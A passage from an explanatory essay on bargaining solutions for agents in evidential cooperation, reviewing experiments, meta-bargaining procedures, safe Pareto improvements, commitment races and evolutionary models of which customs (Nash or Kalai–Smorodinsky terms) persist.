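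Individual rationality may still hold for utility, because someone who dislikes unequal payments can prefer 50 each to keeping 60 alone. Paying players in lottery tickets does not remove this difficulty, because the utility of a player who cares about what the other wins depends on both players' tickets.

### Four solutions as rival conventions

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, compared four solutions more directly. Their subjects were 252 University of Michigan undergraduates, in 21 groups of 12. In each game, two subjects claimed lottery tickets without talking or seeing each other's current claim. If the claims were compatible, each subject got what they had claimed. Otherwise, both got nothing. After every ten real games, each subject had a chance to win $10, and each ticket added one percentage point to that chance.

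Player 1 could get at most 10 tickets and player 2 at most 5. The researchers gave the frontier several corners, so the four solutions were at different points on it. For example, equal gains meant 4.1 tickets each, while the Nash solution gave 8.4 tickets to player 1 and 2.9 to player 2.

Before playing one another, subjects played ten practice games against robots, whose claims moved gradually towards one of the four solutions. A screen showed the latest claim of every possible opponent. In the main treatments, it also showed how many tickets a claim would win on average if those opponents repeated their latest claims. Subjects then played forty real games against changing, anonymous partners, and took each role about half the time.

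The table covers the sixteen groups in the main treatments. It shows claims by players 1 and 2, averaged over the groups' medians.

| Solution used in practice | Tickets under that solution | Claims at the start of the real games | Claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1, 4.1 | 4.75, 3.82 | 6.67, 3.51 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8, 3.4 | 6.52, 3.32 | 7.62, 3.20 |
| Nash | 8.4, 2.9 | 8.00, 2.98 | 8.32, 3.00 |
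| Utilitarian | 9.9, 2.1 | 8.95, 2.33 | 8.54, 2.84 |

Ten practice games were enough to move subjects close to any of the four bargaining solutions, whatever their earlier ideas of fairness. But only the groups that had practised the Nash solution stayed close to the one they had practised. The Kalai–Smorodinsky groups drifted part of the way towards the Nash solution. The egalitarian groups moved a long way from equality, and the utilitarian groups began to move away from the utilitarian solution as soon as the real games started.

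The incentives explain much of this. If two claims fit exactly on a sharp frontier, neither player can gain by changing only their own claim, so every efficient division is an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues therefore blurred the frontier, as Nash had proposed, so that claims slightly beyond it could still succeed, with a probability that fell as they went further. A player then gains from claiming 1% more only if this lowers the chance of success by less than about 1%. In equilibrium, raising either player's claim by 1% lowers the chance of success by about 1%. The effect is the same for both players only close to the Nash solution, where giving one player 1% more means giving the other 1% less.

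Near the egalitarian solution, by contrast, each ticket that player 2 gives up lets player 1 claim almost four more. So player 2 has good reason to claim a little less for safety, and player 1 has good reason to claim much more. At the start of the real games, at least one player in a typical group could have gained about half a ticket per game, worth five cents, by changing their claim. By the end, the possible gain was about a third of a cent.

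Even with the blurring, the game had twelve equilibria, from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5), because claims had to be multiples of 0.1. This range contains the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions but not the other two. Groups usually ended close to one of the equilibria. The players all came from the same university and played the same game forty times, but their ten practice games against robots influenced which equilibrium their group ended near. Player 1's final median claim was between 6.35 and 7.2 in the egalitarian groups, and between 7.85 and 9.3 in the utilitarian groups.

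The utilitarian solution failed even though everybody played both roles and would have averaged 6 tickets per game under it over a whole session, compared with 5.65 under the Nash solution and 4.1 under the egalitarian one. The researchers had thought it might be particularly attractive. But subjects in player 2's role could do better in the current game by claiming more than 2.1, and they did. The typical subject behaved as if the others' claims were fixed, consistent with causal decision theory.

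Five more groups practised the egalitarian solution without seeing their expected winnings, and they drifted even further, to claims of 7.28 and 3.32. This suggests that the screen had not simply taught subjects to maximise. Binmore and colleagues still acknowledge that their display may have made adjusting to others' last claims seem the obvious thing to do, and that their design could not adequately separate the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from the Nash solution.

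The first two practice games give some indication of what people claim before they have adjusted to anyone. The sixteen groups' median claims in those games averaged about 6 for player 1 and 3 for player 2. These are equal fractions of the two players' maximums, as under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though they fall a little short of the frontier. However, subjects could already see the robots' opening claims on the screen and may have based their own claims on them.

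### What subjects called fair

After the last game, the researchers asked each subject what a fair amount would be for each player. The answers closely followed what had happened in the subject's own group. In the main treatments, the median answer for player 1 was between 5.55 and 7.1 tickets in egalitarian groups and between 7.9 and 9 in utilitarian groups. Across all 21 groups, the median amount called fair rose by almost exactly one ticket for each additional ticket that player 1 typically claimed at the end. Individuals' own last claims predicted their answers much less closely, explaining only 14% of the variation.

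Subjects also said whether people in such a situation ought to "play fair" or may use whatever bargaining power they have. Only 89 of the 252, about 35%, said people ought to play fair.

Binmore and colleagues suggest that the experiment may show something about where fairness norms come from. The subjects might also have been justifying their own behaviour. Either way, their agreement about what was fair does not show that they had discovered the same principle. This matters for agents in separate universes, because their histories differ by far more than ten practice games, and each civilisation could sincerely regard its own customary terms as the fair ones.

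### Labels and layout

Details that a bargaining solution ignores can also lead people to unequal terms. Isoni and colleagues review games in which two players, without talking, must both choose the same division from two options. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1993), one division gave the row player 600 points and the column player 200, and the other reversed the amounts. Pairs reached the row player's favourite 19% of the time. The rate rose to 62% when the row player moved first, although the column player could not see the move, and to 96% when the row player could send a non-binding message.

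Layout has a similar effect when the conflict is mild. In an experiment by Isoni and others (2013), two players saw a board with two discs of different value and separately chose which to claim. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. When each player had one disc nearby, and the discs were worth 6 and 5, 76% of players on the left and 78% on the right claimed the nearer one. Players earned about 65% of the available money, compared with 49% when position gave no cue. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, layout hardly helped: players earned 37% with the cue and 35% without it. Agreement on a rule would also matter most to distant agents when payoffs differ greatly.

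In a later study, players who did not know how much each disc was worth to the other claimed the nearer disc less often than players in the corresponding game with known, conflicting interests. Being unable to see a conflict therefore did not make them more likely to follow the focal point.

People also respond to contributions. In a study by Mehta and colleagues (1992), two players held four aces, together worth £10, and each had to claim a share without talking to the other. When each held two aces, 95% claimed £5. When one held three and the other one, about half in each position still claimed £5, but a third of those with one ace claimed only £2.50. Among those with three aces, 24% claimed £6 and only 12% claimed £7.50. Some players treated the aces as a claim to a larger share, although chance alone determined who held them and an anonymous rule would disregard them.

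The same cue can also affect people from different cultures differently. Jackson and Xing (2014) gave American and Indian players two unequal divisions and one equal division. When a label drew attention to an unequal division, the Indians were more likely than the Americans to follow it. The Americans responded more strongly than the Indians when the label drew attention to the equal division.

When people can bargain openly, layout matters less. In experiments where pairs had 90 seconds to revise their claims and could see each other's, players first avoided wasting any of the available money and then tried to limit inequality. Layout mainly influenced who got the larger share when some inequality was unavoidable. These priorities resemble general principles that distant agents might share, but the players were dividing money and could compare the amounts directly.

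### From people to agents who reason from axioms

Equal division of money is the most successful rule in many of these experiments. But agents in ECL have no common currency, so people's violations of scale invariance do not show that distant agents would violate it too.

But people who cannot compare money may not settle on the Nash solution. In the experiments with hidden prizes, players looked for something else to count and divided the chips equally. Alice and Bob might likewise exchange equal amounts of resource, which would leave Alice with no gain. An agent that reasons from axioms would notice that chips are an arbitrary measure, whereas most participants had no need to think about this.

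The experimenters also didn't ask participants which axioms they accept. A pair can satisfy the independence axiom without having considered it, for example by dividing a dollar equally despite an irrelevant limit. Agents who derive a rule from axioms are more like bargaining theorists than like these participants, and theorists who have thought carefully about the axioms still defend different solutions.

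The convergence in Michigan also depended on feedback, since subjects saw the other group members' previous claims and corrected their own over dozens of games. Conventions can form through such trial and error, but agents who never observe one another would have to choose correctly the first time. In a closer test, people would commit to a general rule before seeing any particular problem, and would be paid only if an unseen partner had chosen a compatible one.

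## What happens when agents bring different rules?

Carol and Dan may agree on the feasible set and the disagreement point but choose different bargaining solutions. The Nash solution gives Carol 6 and Dan 3, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Carol 7.2 and Dan 2.4. Suppose each claims their own share under the solution they chose. Both get what they claimed if the two claims are feasible together, and nothing otherwise.

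| Carol's rule | Dan's rule | Carol gets | Dan gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 6 | 3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6 | 2.4 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Carol claims 7.2 and Dan claims 3, but he can have at most 2.4 if she gets 7.2. In the row above, both claims can be met with some left over. Dan could have had 3 without Carol getting less, or Carol could have had 7.2 without Dan getting less.

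If both use the same rule, neither gains by switching alone, so each of the top two rows is an equilibrium. Carol prefers one and Dan prefers the other, so they face another bargaining problem, this time over which rule to use instead of which outcome to choose.

Each agent's safe choice is the rule that the other prefers. Carol gets 6 for certain with the Nash solution. With the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, she gets 7.2 if Dan uses it too and nothing if he doesn't, so it is the better choice only if she is more than 5/6 sure that he will. For Dan, claiming 3 is better than a certain 2.4 only if he is more than 80% sure that Carol will use the Nash solution. If neither is that sure, both make the safe choice and get (6, 2.4).

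As with Alice and Bob, reasoning alike does not determine the terms they agree on. If Carol and Dan each pick the rule that suits them best, they get nothing, and if each gives way, they fall short of the frontier.

Clashing rules do more harm in Carol and Dan's game than they have to in ECL, where nobody needs to approve anyone else's terms. Alice and Bob each spend what their own rule prescribes, and they lose little if their rules differ. Carol and Dan's game fits cases in which the two contributions are worthless unless they match, or in which agents refuse to help anyone whose terms they reject.

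### Van Damme's procedure

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) introduced a procedure for agents who propose different rules. The procedure removes every outcome that gives either agent more than it claimed, and both agents then apply their rules again to what remains. They repeat this until both claims can be met at once.

Suppose Carol uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Dan uses the Nash solution. Their claims of 7.2 and 3 become the caps, so Carol's largest possible gain falls from 12 to 7.2 and Dan's from 4 to 3. Her rule now requires x/7.2 = y/3, which meets the frontier at about (6.55, 2.73), so she claims 6.55. Dan still claims 3, because (6, 3) is still available and has the largest product of gains. In the next two rounds, Carol's claim falls to 6.26 and then 6.13. Each round roughly halves its distance from 6, so the claims approach the Nash outcome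 of (6, 3).

Van Damme's theorem covers two-agent rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, scale invariance, symmetry and *risk sensitivity*, which requires that an agent not lose when the other becomes more risk-averse. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that if each agent may propose any such rule and the procedure determines the result, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that when both agents propose it, neither can gain by proposing another rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not an equilibrium for Carol and Dan, because if both propose it, Dan can raise his payoff from 2.4 to 3 by switching to the Nash solution.

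Anyone who rejects independence of irrelevant alternatives can reject the procedure on the same grounds, because it removes outcomes that nobody has claimed and asks the agents to choose again. Carol ends up claiming less because her rule responds to the removal, while Dan keeps his claim because his rule does not. The theorem therefore gives the Nash solution less new support than it seems to, even though it does not require the rules to satisfy independence.

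The procedure also gives Carol no reason to adopt the Nash solution. If Dan uses it, they end up with the Nash terms and she gets 6, whichever of the two rules she proposes. If Dan uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, she gets 7.2 by proposing the same rule and only 6 by proposing Nash's. She can therefore keep using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution at no risk.

### Why this procedure and not another?

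*A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) points out that van Damme's procedure is not always Pareto optimal. If Carol proposes the Nash solution and Dan proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their claims of 6 and 2.4 can both be met, and the caps prevent either from getting more. Naeve-Steinweg modifies the procedure to remove this flaw and reaches the same conclusions about the Nash solution.

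More seriously, other procedures favour other rules. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), the economist Chun altered van Damme's procedure in 1988 so that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution became the only optimal one. Chun's version also fails Pareto optimality, but it too can be repaired without losing the result. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure so that only the egalitarian solution is always an equilibrium.

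Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, analyse a procedure that works upwards from the disagreement point, improving it in steps until it reaches the frontier. If each step guarantees each agent the smaller of their payoffs under the two proposed rules, Carol and Dan start again from (6, 2.4). The frontier above that point is a straight line from (6, 3) to (7.2, 2.4), and both rules pick its midpoint, (6.6, 2.7). This is halfway between their proposals, whereas van Damme's procedure gives Dan everything he asked for.

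Small details of the bargaining procedure can determine which solution players reach. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) models players who can revise their claims to reach a compromise or press them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The equilibrium is the Nash solution if the rules allow no revisions and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they allow all revisions.

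Nalebuff expects each side in a negotiation to pick the perspective that favours it, and each side would pick a procedure the same way. Carol would propose Chun's and Dan would propose van Damme's, so they would need another procedure to choose between those. Adding procedures can end the disagreement only if one of them is more obvious than any of the rules it chooses between. Capping people at what they ask for is a natural idea, but it takes longer to explain than maximising a product.

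The literature leans somewhat towards the Nash solution. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) supports it with a game that removes two of van Damme's restrictions by allowing any number of players and any bargaining solution as a proposal. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) also arrives at it, through a process of concessions, though only for agents with a particular pair of egalitarian criteria. These results are useful to someone deciding which rule to adopt. But agents who have already adopted different rules could use such a procedure only if each knew the other's rule and both had thought of the same procedure.

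### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Agents can also limit the damage without agreeing on any rule or procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* considers two agents who get 8 each if they fail to agree. One thinks that (12, 12) is fair, and the other thinks that (11, 13) is. If the first agent gives in, it rewards others for skewing their ideas of fairness, but if it refuses outright, both get only 8. Yudkowsky suggests that it accept something like (10, 11). The other agent then does worse by insisting on (11, 13) than it would have by accepting (12, 12). His principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if *both* sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

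A commenter achieved the same effect with a lottery. The first agent accepts (11, 13) with a probability of 80% and otherwise refuses, so the other agent's expected payoff is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would have got from the fair terms. Udell recommends this version as a general policy for traders, drawing on a web novel that Yudkowsky co-wrote. In a comment on Udell's post, Tom Shlomi gives a formula for the probability, with payoffs measured from the disagreement point. If the proposer would get Y from fair terms but asks for a larger Y′, the other side should accept with a probability just below Y/Y′.

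If Dan thinks (6, 3) is fair and Carol offers (7.2, 2.4), he accepts with a probability just under 6/7.2, or 5/6. Carol can then expect slightly less than 6 and Dan slightly less than 2, so she would have done better to offer the terms he considers fair. Compared with accepting for certain, his policy lowers his expected payoff by about 0.4 and hers by about 1.2. If Dan offers (6, 3) and Carol considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fair, she accepts with a probability just under 80%, so she can expect about 4.8 and he can expect about 2.4.

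The policy doesn't require a common scale, since the unit of the proposer's utility cancels out in Y/Y′, but the responder has to know the proposer's utilities up to the choice of unit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, asked whether a proposer could exploit a gullible responder by lying about what it wants. Shlomi replied that every bargaining solution that selects points on the Pareto frontier has this weakness. Distant agents can't lie to one another, but wrong guesses about each other's utilities can have similar results.

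If both agents follow the policy and know each other's views, they can avoid most of the loss. Stuart Armstrong proposed in reply to Yudkowsky that each agent should get what the *other* considers its fair share. Carol would get the 6 that Dan thinks she deserves, and Dan would get the 2.4 that Carol thinks he deserves. They could do this with a lottery that has a 50% chance of Carol's terms, a 40% chance of Dan's and a 10% chance of no deal. Shlomi suspects that most reasonable solutions are similar enough for agents who use different ones to end up close to the frontier. Alice and Bob do, but at (6, 2.4) Dan gets a fifth less than he could have had without Carol getting any less.

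Other commenters noticed a gap in Armstrong's rule. Carol's idea of fairness affects only Dan's payoff, so she could declare (10, 1) fair and leave him with 1. She would neither gain nor lose by doing this, so the slightest malice or carelessness could lead her to do it. Yudkowsky's version avoids the problem by slightly reducing an agent's payoff for each step away from what the other thinks is fair.

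*Cooperative Oracles* gives an example. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Each thinks that it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each will let the other have 0.8, minus 0.1 for every unit that its own payoff falls below 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each of them about 0.77. Under Armstrong's rule, each would get 0.8. Each player therefore loses 0.2 because of the disagreement and another 0.03 because of the reduction that gives them an incentive to be moderate.

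None of this determines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that the agents already have some definition of fairness, and argues that his policy then gives everyone an incentive to follow "the Galactic Schelling Point". One commenter identified this point as the outcome with the largest product of gains over the Nash equilibrium, which is Treutlein's default version of the Nash solution. The commenter argued that no other reasonable function is invariant to changes of scale. That argument is not enough, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also scale-invariant, and Carol could have made the same claim for her rule.

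### Normative disagreement between learning systems

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov, Treutlein and colleagues study the problem in AI systems that different developers train separately. They define *normative disagreement* as disagreement about which principle to use when choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone, and they represent each principle by a *welfare function*, which scores outcomes. Two companies might each train a negotiating system to be fair, but use different welfare functions and never compare them before the systems meet.

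The smallest example is a version of the concert problem. If both players choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and otherwise they get nothing. A rule that maximises the sum of utilities picks Bach, while one that favours equality picks Stravinsky. A fair coin toss between the two gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would also choose the coin toss, since it gives both players three quarters of their maximum payoff.

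Such disagreements don't arise in symmetric games if the players can toss a coin that both observe, because every welfare function that treats the players impartially then recommends the symmetric lottery. Impartiality also rules out some outcomes in asymmetric games. If the choice is between (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function favours the second outcome, although it is Pareto optimal. Players can still disagree about the remaining outcomes if they hold different but defensible principles.

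The researchers use one algorithm that learns to cooperate by maximising a given welfare function and switches to punishment if the other player departs from that form of cooperation. This works when both players have the same welfare function. When they don't, each can mistake the other's idea of cooperation for a violation. In a grid game the researchers built, two players can collect one kind of coin only together, and these coins benefit one player more than the other. Always collecting them maximises the total payoff. A player whose welfare function also includes equality would let the disadvantaged player sometimes take another coin alone, but a player that maximises only the total could punish this.

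Stastny and colleagues found that typical algorithms for learning to cooperate fail in games of this kind. *Norm-adaptive* policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances, cooperated significantly more. Their version of these policies in effect searches for a welfare function that both systems accept.

However, flexibility can make an agent easier to exploit. If Dan accepts both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, he never clashes with a Carol who accepts only one of them, but a stubborn Carol then always gets 7.2. If he accepts only the Nash solution, she can't exploit him, but they may end up with nothing. Stastny and colleagues conclude that norm-adaptive policies cannot remove this trade-off. Two flexible agents can also favour different procedures for resolving disagreements about norms. Agents in ECL also have no history of play to adapt to, so they can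 adapt only to what they predict.

### Making a clash less costly

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements* for people who delegate a game to representatives and cannot assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. These people change their representatives' instructions so that everyone is sure to do at least as well as they would have under the original ones, however the game would have gone. For instance, two parties whose delegates might go to war over a territory could tell them to hold a lottery instead, with the same chances of winning as the war.

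*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) extends the idea to players who do have probabilities. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before acting. In the paper's example, two AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these payoffs, the third is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth nothing to either. Each player may submit a program that always demands its favourite slot, because it is confident enough that the other will yield. The meeting then never happens, even though each program can read the other's code.

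A *renegotiation program* first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is inefficient and both programs specify the same improvement on it, each plays its part in that improvement. Otherwise, each follows its original plan. Here, both programs could specify the third slot as the improvement on any clash, which would give each side 1 instead of nothing.

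Players will always use some renegotiation program if they don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate, and if they prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume the first condition to address the worry that a soft fallback weakens a player's bargaining position. More precisely, they assume that if renegotiation fails, the other side treats a renegotiation program just as it would have treated the original plan inside it.

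The players still have to coordinate on an improvement, so part of the original problem remains. The paper's main theorem addresses this part by showing that, under similar assumptions, players always at least weakly prefer programs that guarantee each of them the lowest payoff it could get at any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 each. A player can't get a worse deal by being willing to accept this payoff, since no efficient agreement would have given it less. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that this guarantee is the best possible in general, because players may fail to coordinate on anything better.

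The guarantee is weak for Carol and Dan. Their frontier runs from (4, 4) to (12, 0), so Carol's lowest efficient payoff is 4 and Dan's is 0. If both had already ruled out all terms except those between the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes, their lowest payoffs would be 6 and 2.4, and they could safely fall back on (6, 2.4). Agents who accept enough of the same axioms to narrow the range of terms can therefore avoid most of the loss from a clash, even if they never agree on a single rule.

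DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can read each other exactly. They describe this setting as idealised and leave relaxing the assumption to later work. Distant agents would have to predict one another's willingness to renegotiate instead of reading it. An evidential reasoner could take its own willingness as some evidence of theirs, but the agents would still have to think of the same fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

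### Commitment races

So far, Carol and Dan have chosen their rules at the same time. If Carol can commit to hers first and Dan knows it, she chooses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and his best reply is to use it too and take 2.4. If Dan goes first, he chooses the Nash solution and Carol follows. Carol gets 1.2 more by going first than by following, and Dan gets 0.6 more. If they can commit to any claim, the advantage of going first is larger, since Carol could claim 11 and leave Dan with only 0.5. But if both commit before learning what the other has done, they may get nothing.

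Kokotajlo calls this a *commitment race*. Such a race can happen without messages or even a shared timeline. If Dan tries to work out what Carol will do, Carol gains from being an agent who commits early in her reasoning, because Dan will then discover the commitment and adapt to it. Thinking longer would help her choose a better commitment, but it also makes her more likely to discover a commitment of Dan's first and have to adapt to it. Everyone would be better off if all agents thought carefully before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, so agents may commit before they know enough to do it well.

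Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not see the danger and wait, because the pressure to commit acts on them before they are wise enough to resist it. Another suggestion is to commit with an escape clause. An agent that knows only the Nash solution might resolve to punish everyone who demands anything else, and later discover that a partner had honestly derived the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Its commitment should therefore exempt reasonable rules it had not considered and compensate partners it punished by mistake. Kokotajlo thinks well of such proposals but warns that they may have flaws nobody has noticed. A change of mind can also come too late when agents only predict each other. If Dan can follow only the early part of Carol's reasoning, he will never learn that she later reconsidered.

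Udell proposes avoiding commitment races by sometimes refusing unfair offers. A commenter, Dagon, objected that this policy "just tries to win" the race. If Carol has already committed to terms she cannot revise, Dan's occasional refusals leave them both worse off without changing her terms. The policy influences Carol only if she foresees it before she commits.

Shlomi answers with the evidential argument against self-serving terms. If you must divide $10 with someone who reasons as you do, resolving to accept at least $8 mostly makes them more likely to have done the same. Dagon asks why anyone should expect a trading partner to be so similar. This is a good objection for trade in general, but ECL already assumes similar agents.

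Even in ECL, though, the similarity may not extend to how early agents commit. Carol's early commitment is evidence about other agents who commit early, but weaker evidence about those who deliberate. If more than five sixths of the agents in Dan's position deliberate and then accept her terms, she can expect more than the 6 she would get by playing safe. If the agents who deliberate accept her terms only five sixths of the time, she gets at most 6 on average from them and nothing from anyone who has already committed to the Nash solution. If she can predict this response, she no longer expects to gain by committing early.

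## How could use of one simple rule spread?

Treutlein expects similar agents elsewhere to adopt whatever simple rule humans adopt. One civilisation's choice is evidence of what the others choose, but does not influence them. Among agents who meet or learn from one another, a rule can spread from one agent to the next. Each agent who adopts it makes the others more likely to deal with someone who uses it, which changes what is best for them.

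### Evidence and influence

These two routes can favour different rules. In the game of choosing a rule, Carol and Dan get (6, 3) if both use Nash and (7.2, 2.4) if both use Kalai–Smorodinsky. They get (6, 2.4) if both give way and nothing if both insist. Suppose every agent is equally likely to be in Carol's position or Dan's, uses the same rule in both, and measures both payoffs in its own utility.

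The more agents use a rule, the more each of its users gets on average. Suppose agents meet at random in a large population where a share p uses the Nash solution and the rest use Kalai–Smorodinsky. A Nash user always gets 6 in Carol's position. In Dan's position it gets 3 if its partner also uses the Nash solution and nothing otherwise, so its average over the two positions is (6 + 3p)/2. A Kalai–Smorodinsky user always gets 2.4 in Dan's position. In Carol's position it gets 7.2 if its partner uses the same rule and nothing otherwise, so its average is (9.6 − 7.2p)/2. A Nash user therefore gets more on average once p exceeds 6/17, about 35%.

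Suppose agents gradually switch to whichever rule gives them better results. They all end up using the Nash solution if more than 35% start with it, and the rival rule if fewer do. A population can therefore stay with the Nash solution even though its members would do slightly better on average if they all switched to the rival.

When agents reason alike, an agent's own choice is evidence about its partner's. Suppose an agent doesn't know how common each rule is, but whichever rule it picks, its partner picks the same one with probability q. Its expected payoff is then (6 + 3q)/2 with the Nash solution and (2.4 + 7.2q)/2 with Kalai–Smorodinsky. The Nash solution is better when q is below 6/7, about 86%, and Kalai–Smorodinsky is better above that. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives a higher expected payoff when both agents use it, but it is the better choice only if mismatches are rare, because a mismatched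 user can lose 7.2 in Carol's position, while a mismatched Nash user can lose only 3, in Dan's.

Both thresholds are specific to this example. If everything in Dan's position were worth three times as much, the two rules would lead to (6, 9) and (7.2, 7.2). The Nash solution would then spread only if more than about 52% of the population used it, and an evidential reasoner would prefer it only when q is *above* 2/3.

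An agent may also have both kinds of information. In the original example, suppose its partner has probability c of being so similar that the two are certain to choose alike, and otherwise comes from the mixed population. When c is one half, the Nash solution is better only if more than 41% of the population uses it, compared with 35% when c is zero. When c is 80%, the threshold is 59%, and when c is above about 92%, Kalai–Smorodinsky is better even if everyone else in the population uses the Nash solution.

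A contributor to the forum LessWrong has suggested that developers agree on one bargaining solution and train enough AI systems to use it that it becomes the focal point for later systems. The contributor was unsure how many would be enough, suggesting "more than 1/3rd?" or perhaps only those from prominent projects. Another participant objected that a superintelligence would have every incentive to be good at bargaining, so it would not need humans to work out the theory for it. The contributor replied that such systems will probably descend from today's language models and might use whatever rule their training gave them without reflecting on it.

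The best rule partly depends on what others use, which the objection leaves out. A very capable agent still does best to match its partners, just as a brilliant driver keeps to the local side of the road. However, capable agents might also find it easier to switch to another rule together. The figure of one third is close to 6/17, but it would not be enough in the version where Dan's position is worth more. For agents who can never meet these systems, the training would at most be evidence. Treutlein also cautions that promoting ECL could make other risks from advanced AI worse.

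### Customs that survive mistakes

Agents in ECL can still influence people in their own civilisations. Someone who persuades her colleagues to use the Nash solution gets evidence that similar people in other civilisations are persuading theirs. Whether those people succeed depends partly on local customs. If customs were purely accidental, civilisations would often end up with different ones. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour in a population changes as its members learn from one another, offers some reasons to expect a common tendency.

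In *Conventional Contracts*, Young (1998) calls a contract conventional if each side expects the other to insist on it because it is the standard one. Such terms can last simply because they are already in place. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, a case study of farming in Illinois, Young and Burke (2000) argue that an established standard tends to last because it creates expectations about what is fair.

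This would preserve almost any terms, so Young asks which ones survive when people sometimes make mistakes. In his model, one large group is always in Carol's position and another is always in Dan's. Agents look at how the other group has behaved recently and choose the best reply. Occasionally an agent does something else, by accident or to see what happens. A long enough run of these mistakes can upset any custom, but some customs require longer runs than others. If mistakes are rare, the population will in the long run spend nearly all its time at or near the customs that are hardest to upset. Game theorists call these *stochastically stable*.

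In Young's 1993 model, agents make claims, and compatible claims succeed even if they leave part of the total unclaimed. Hwang, Lim and colleagues report in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* that the custom that lasts in this model is the Nash solution, or close to it.

When the Nash terms are the custom, Dans switch to their safe claim of 2.4 once more than 20% of Carols claim 7.2 by mistake. When the Kalai–Smorodinsky terms are the custom, Carols switch to their safe claim of 6 once more than a sixth of Dans (about 17%) claim 3 by mistake. It therefore takes fewer mistakes to upset the Kalai–Smorodinsky terms than the Nash terms.

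Dan gives up 20% of his payoff by moving from 3 to 2.4, and Carol gives up about 17% of hers by moving from 7.2 to 6. The side that would lose the smaller percentage gives way more easily. When two customs are close together, comparing these percentages always gives the same result as comparing the products of the payoffs. The custom with the larger product is harder to upset. Here that is the one that gives Dan 3 and Carol 6, with a product of 18 against 17.28.

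Young's 1998 model favours terms close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In this model, each side names a complete contract, and both get nothing unless the two contracts match exactly. Suppose everyone follows the Nash terms, which give Carol 6, and then a share s of Dans mistakenly offer her 12, her maximum. Switching to the new terms gives her 12s on average and staying gives her 6(1 − s), so she switches once s exceeds one third. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky terms she gets 7.2, so the mistake has to reach 37.5% of Dans before she switches. The same reasoning applies when Carols mistakenly offer Dan his maximum of 4.

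The table compares the two models. For the claims game, it covers the case where Carol's claims move in steps of 0.1, Dan's move in steps of 0.05, and the mistake is to claim one step too much.

| Custom | Claims game: Carols who must err | Claims game: Dans who must err | Contract game: Carols who must err | Contract game: Dans who must err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash (6, 3) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
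| Kalai–Smorodinsky (7.2, 2.4) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

A custom's security depends on its weaker side, the one with the lower figure. In the claims game, that figure is 1.7% for the Nash terms and 1.4% for the Kalai–Smorodinsky terms. In the contract game, it is 33.3% for Nash and 37.5% for Kalai–Smorodinsky.

The outcome depends on what each game assumes happens when somebody asks for too little. In the claims game, a Carol who claims 6 still gets 6 from a Dan who claims nothing. She would risk claiming 12 only if more than half of Dans were that generous, so small, greedy mistakes are the main threat to a custom. In the contract game, a Carol who follows the custom gets no deal with an overly generous Dan, so a much smaller share of generous Dans makes it worthwhile for her to switch. The appeal of switching depends on the most she could get, which affects the Kalai–Smorodinsky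 solution but not the Nash solution.

ECL is more like the claims game in this respect, because nobody loses when a distant agent asks for less than it could have had. But asking for too much by mistake does less damage in ECL than in either model, because contributions don't have to match exactly.

The 1993 result also depends on how much each side knows. A few mistakes are less likely to mislead agents who look at more precedents, so those agents get better terms. If Carols looked at 300 past claims and Dans at 200, the custom hardest to upset would be close to (7.2, 2.4). At those terms, about four mistakes in a sample could make either side give way. This is a weighted Nash solution, in which the side with more information has more bargaining power.

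### Which mistakes do people make?

In Young's models, all mistakes are equally likely. Hwang and colleagues study what happens in the contract game if agents err only by asking for more, or if they are less likely to make mistakes that reduce their payoffs more (*logit choice*). Each combination of these assumptions leads to a different solution.

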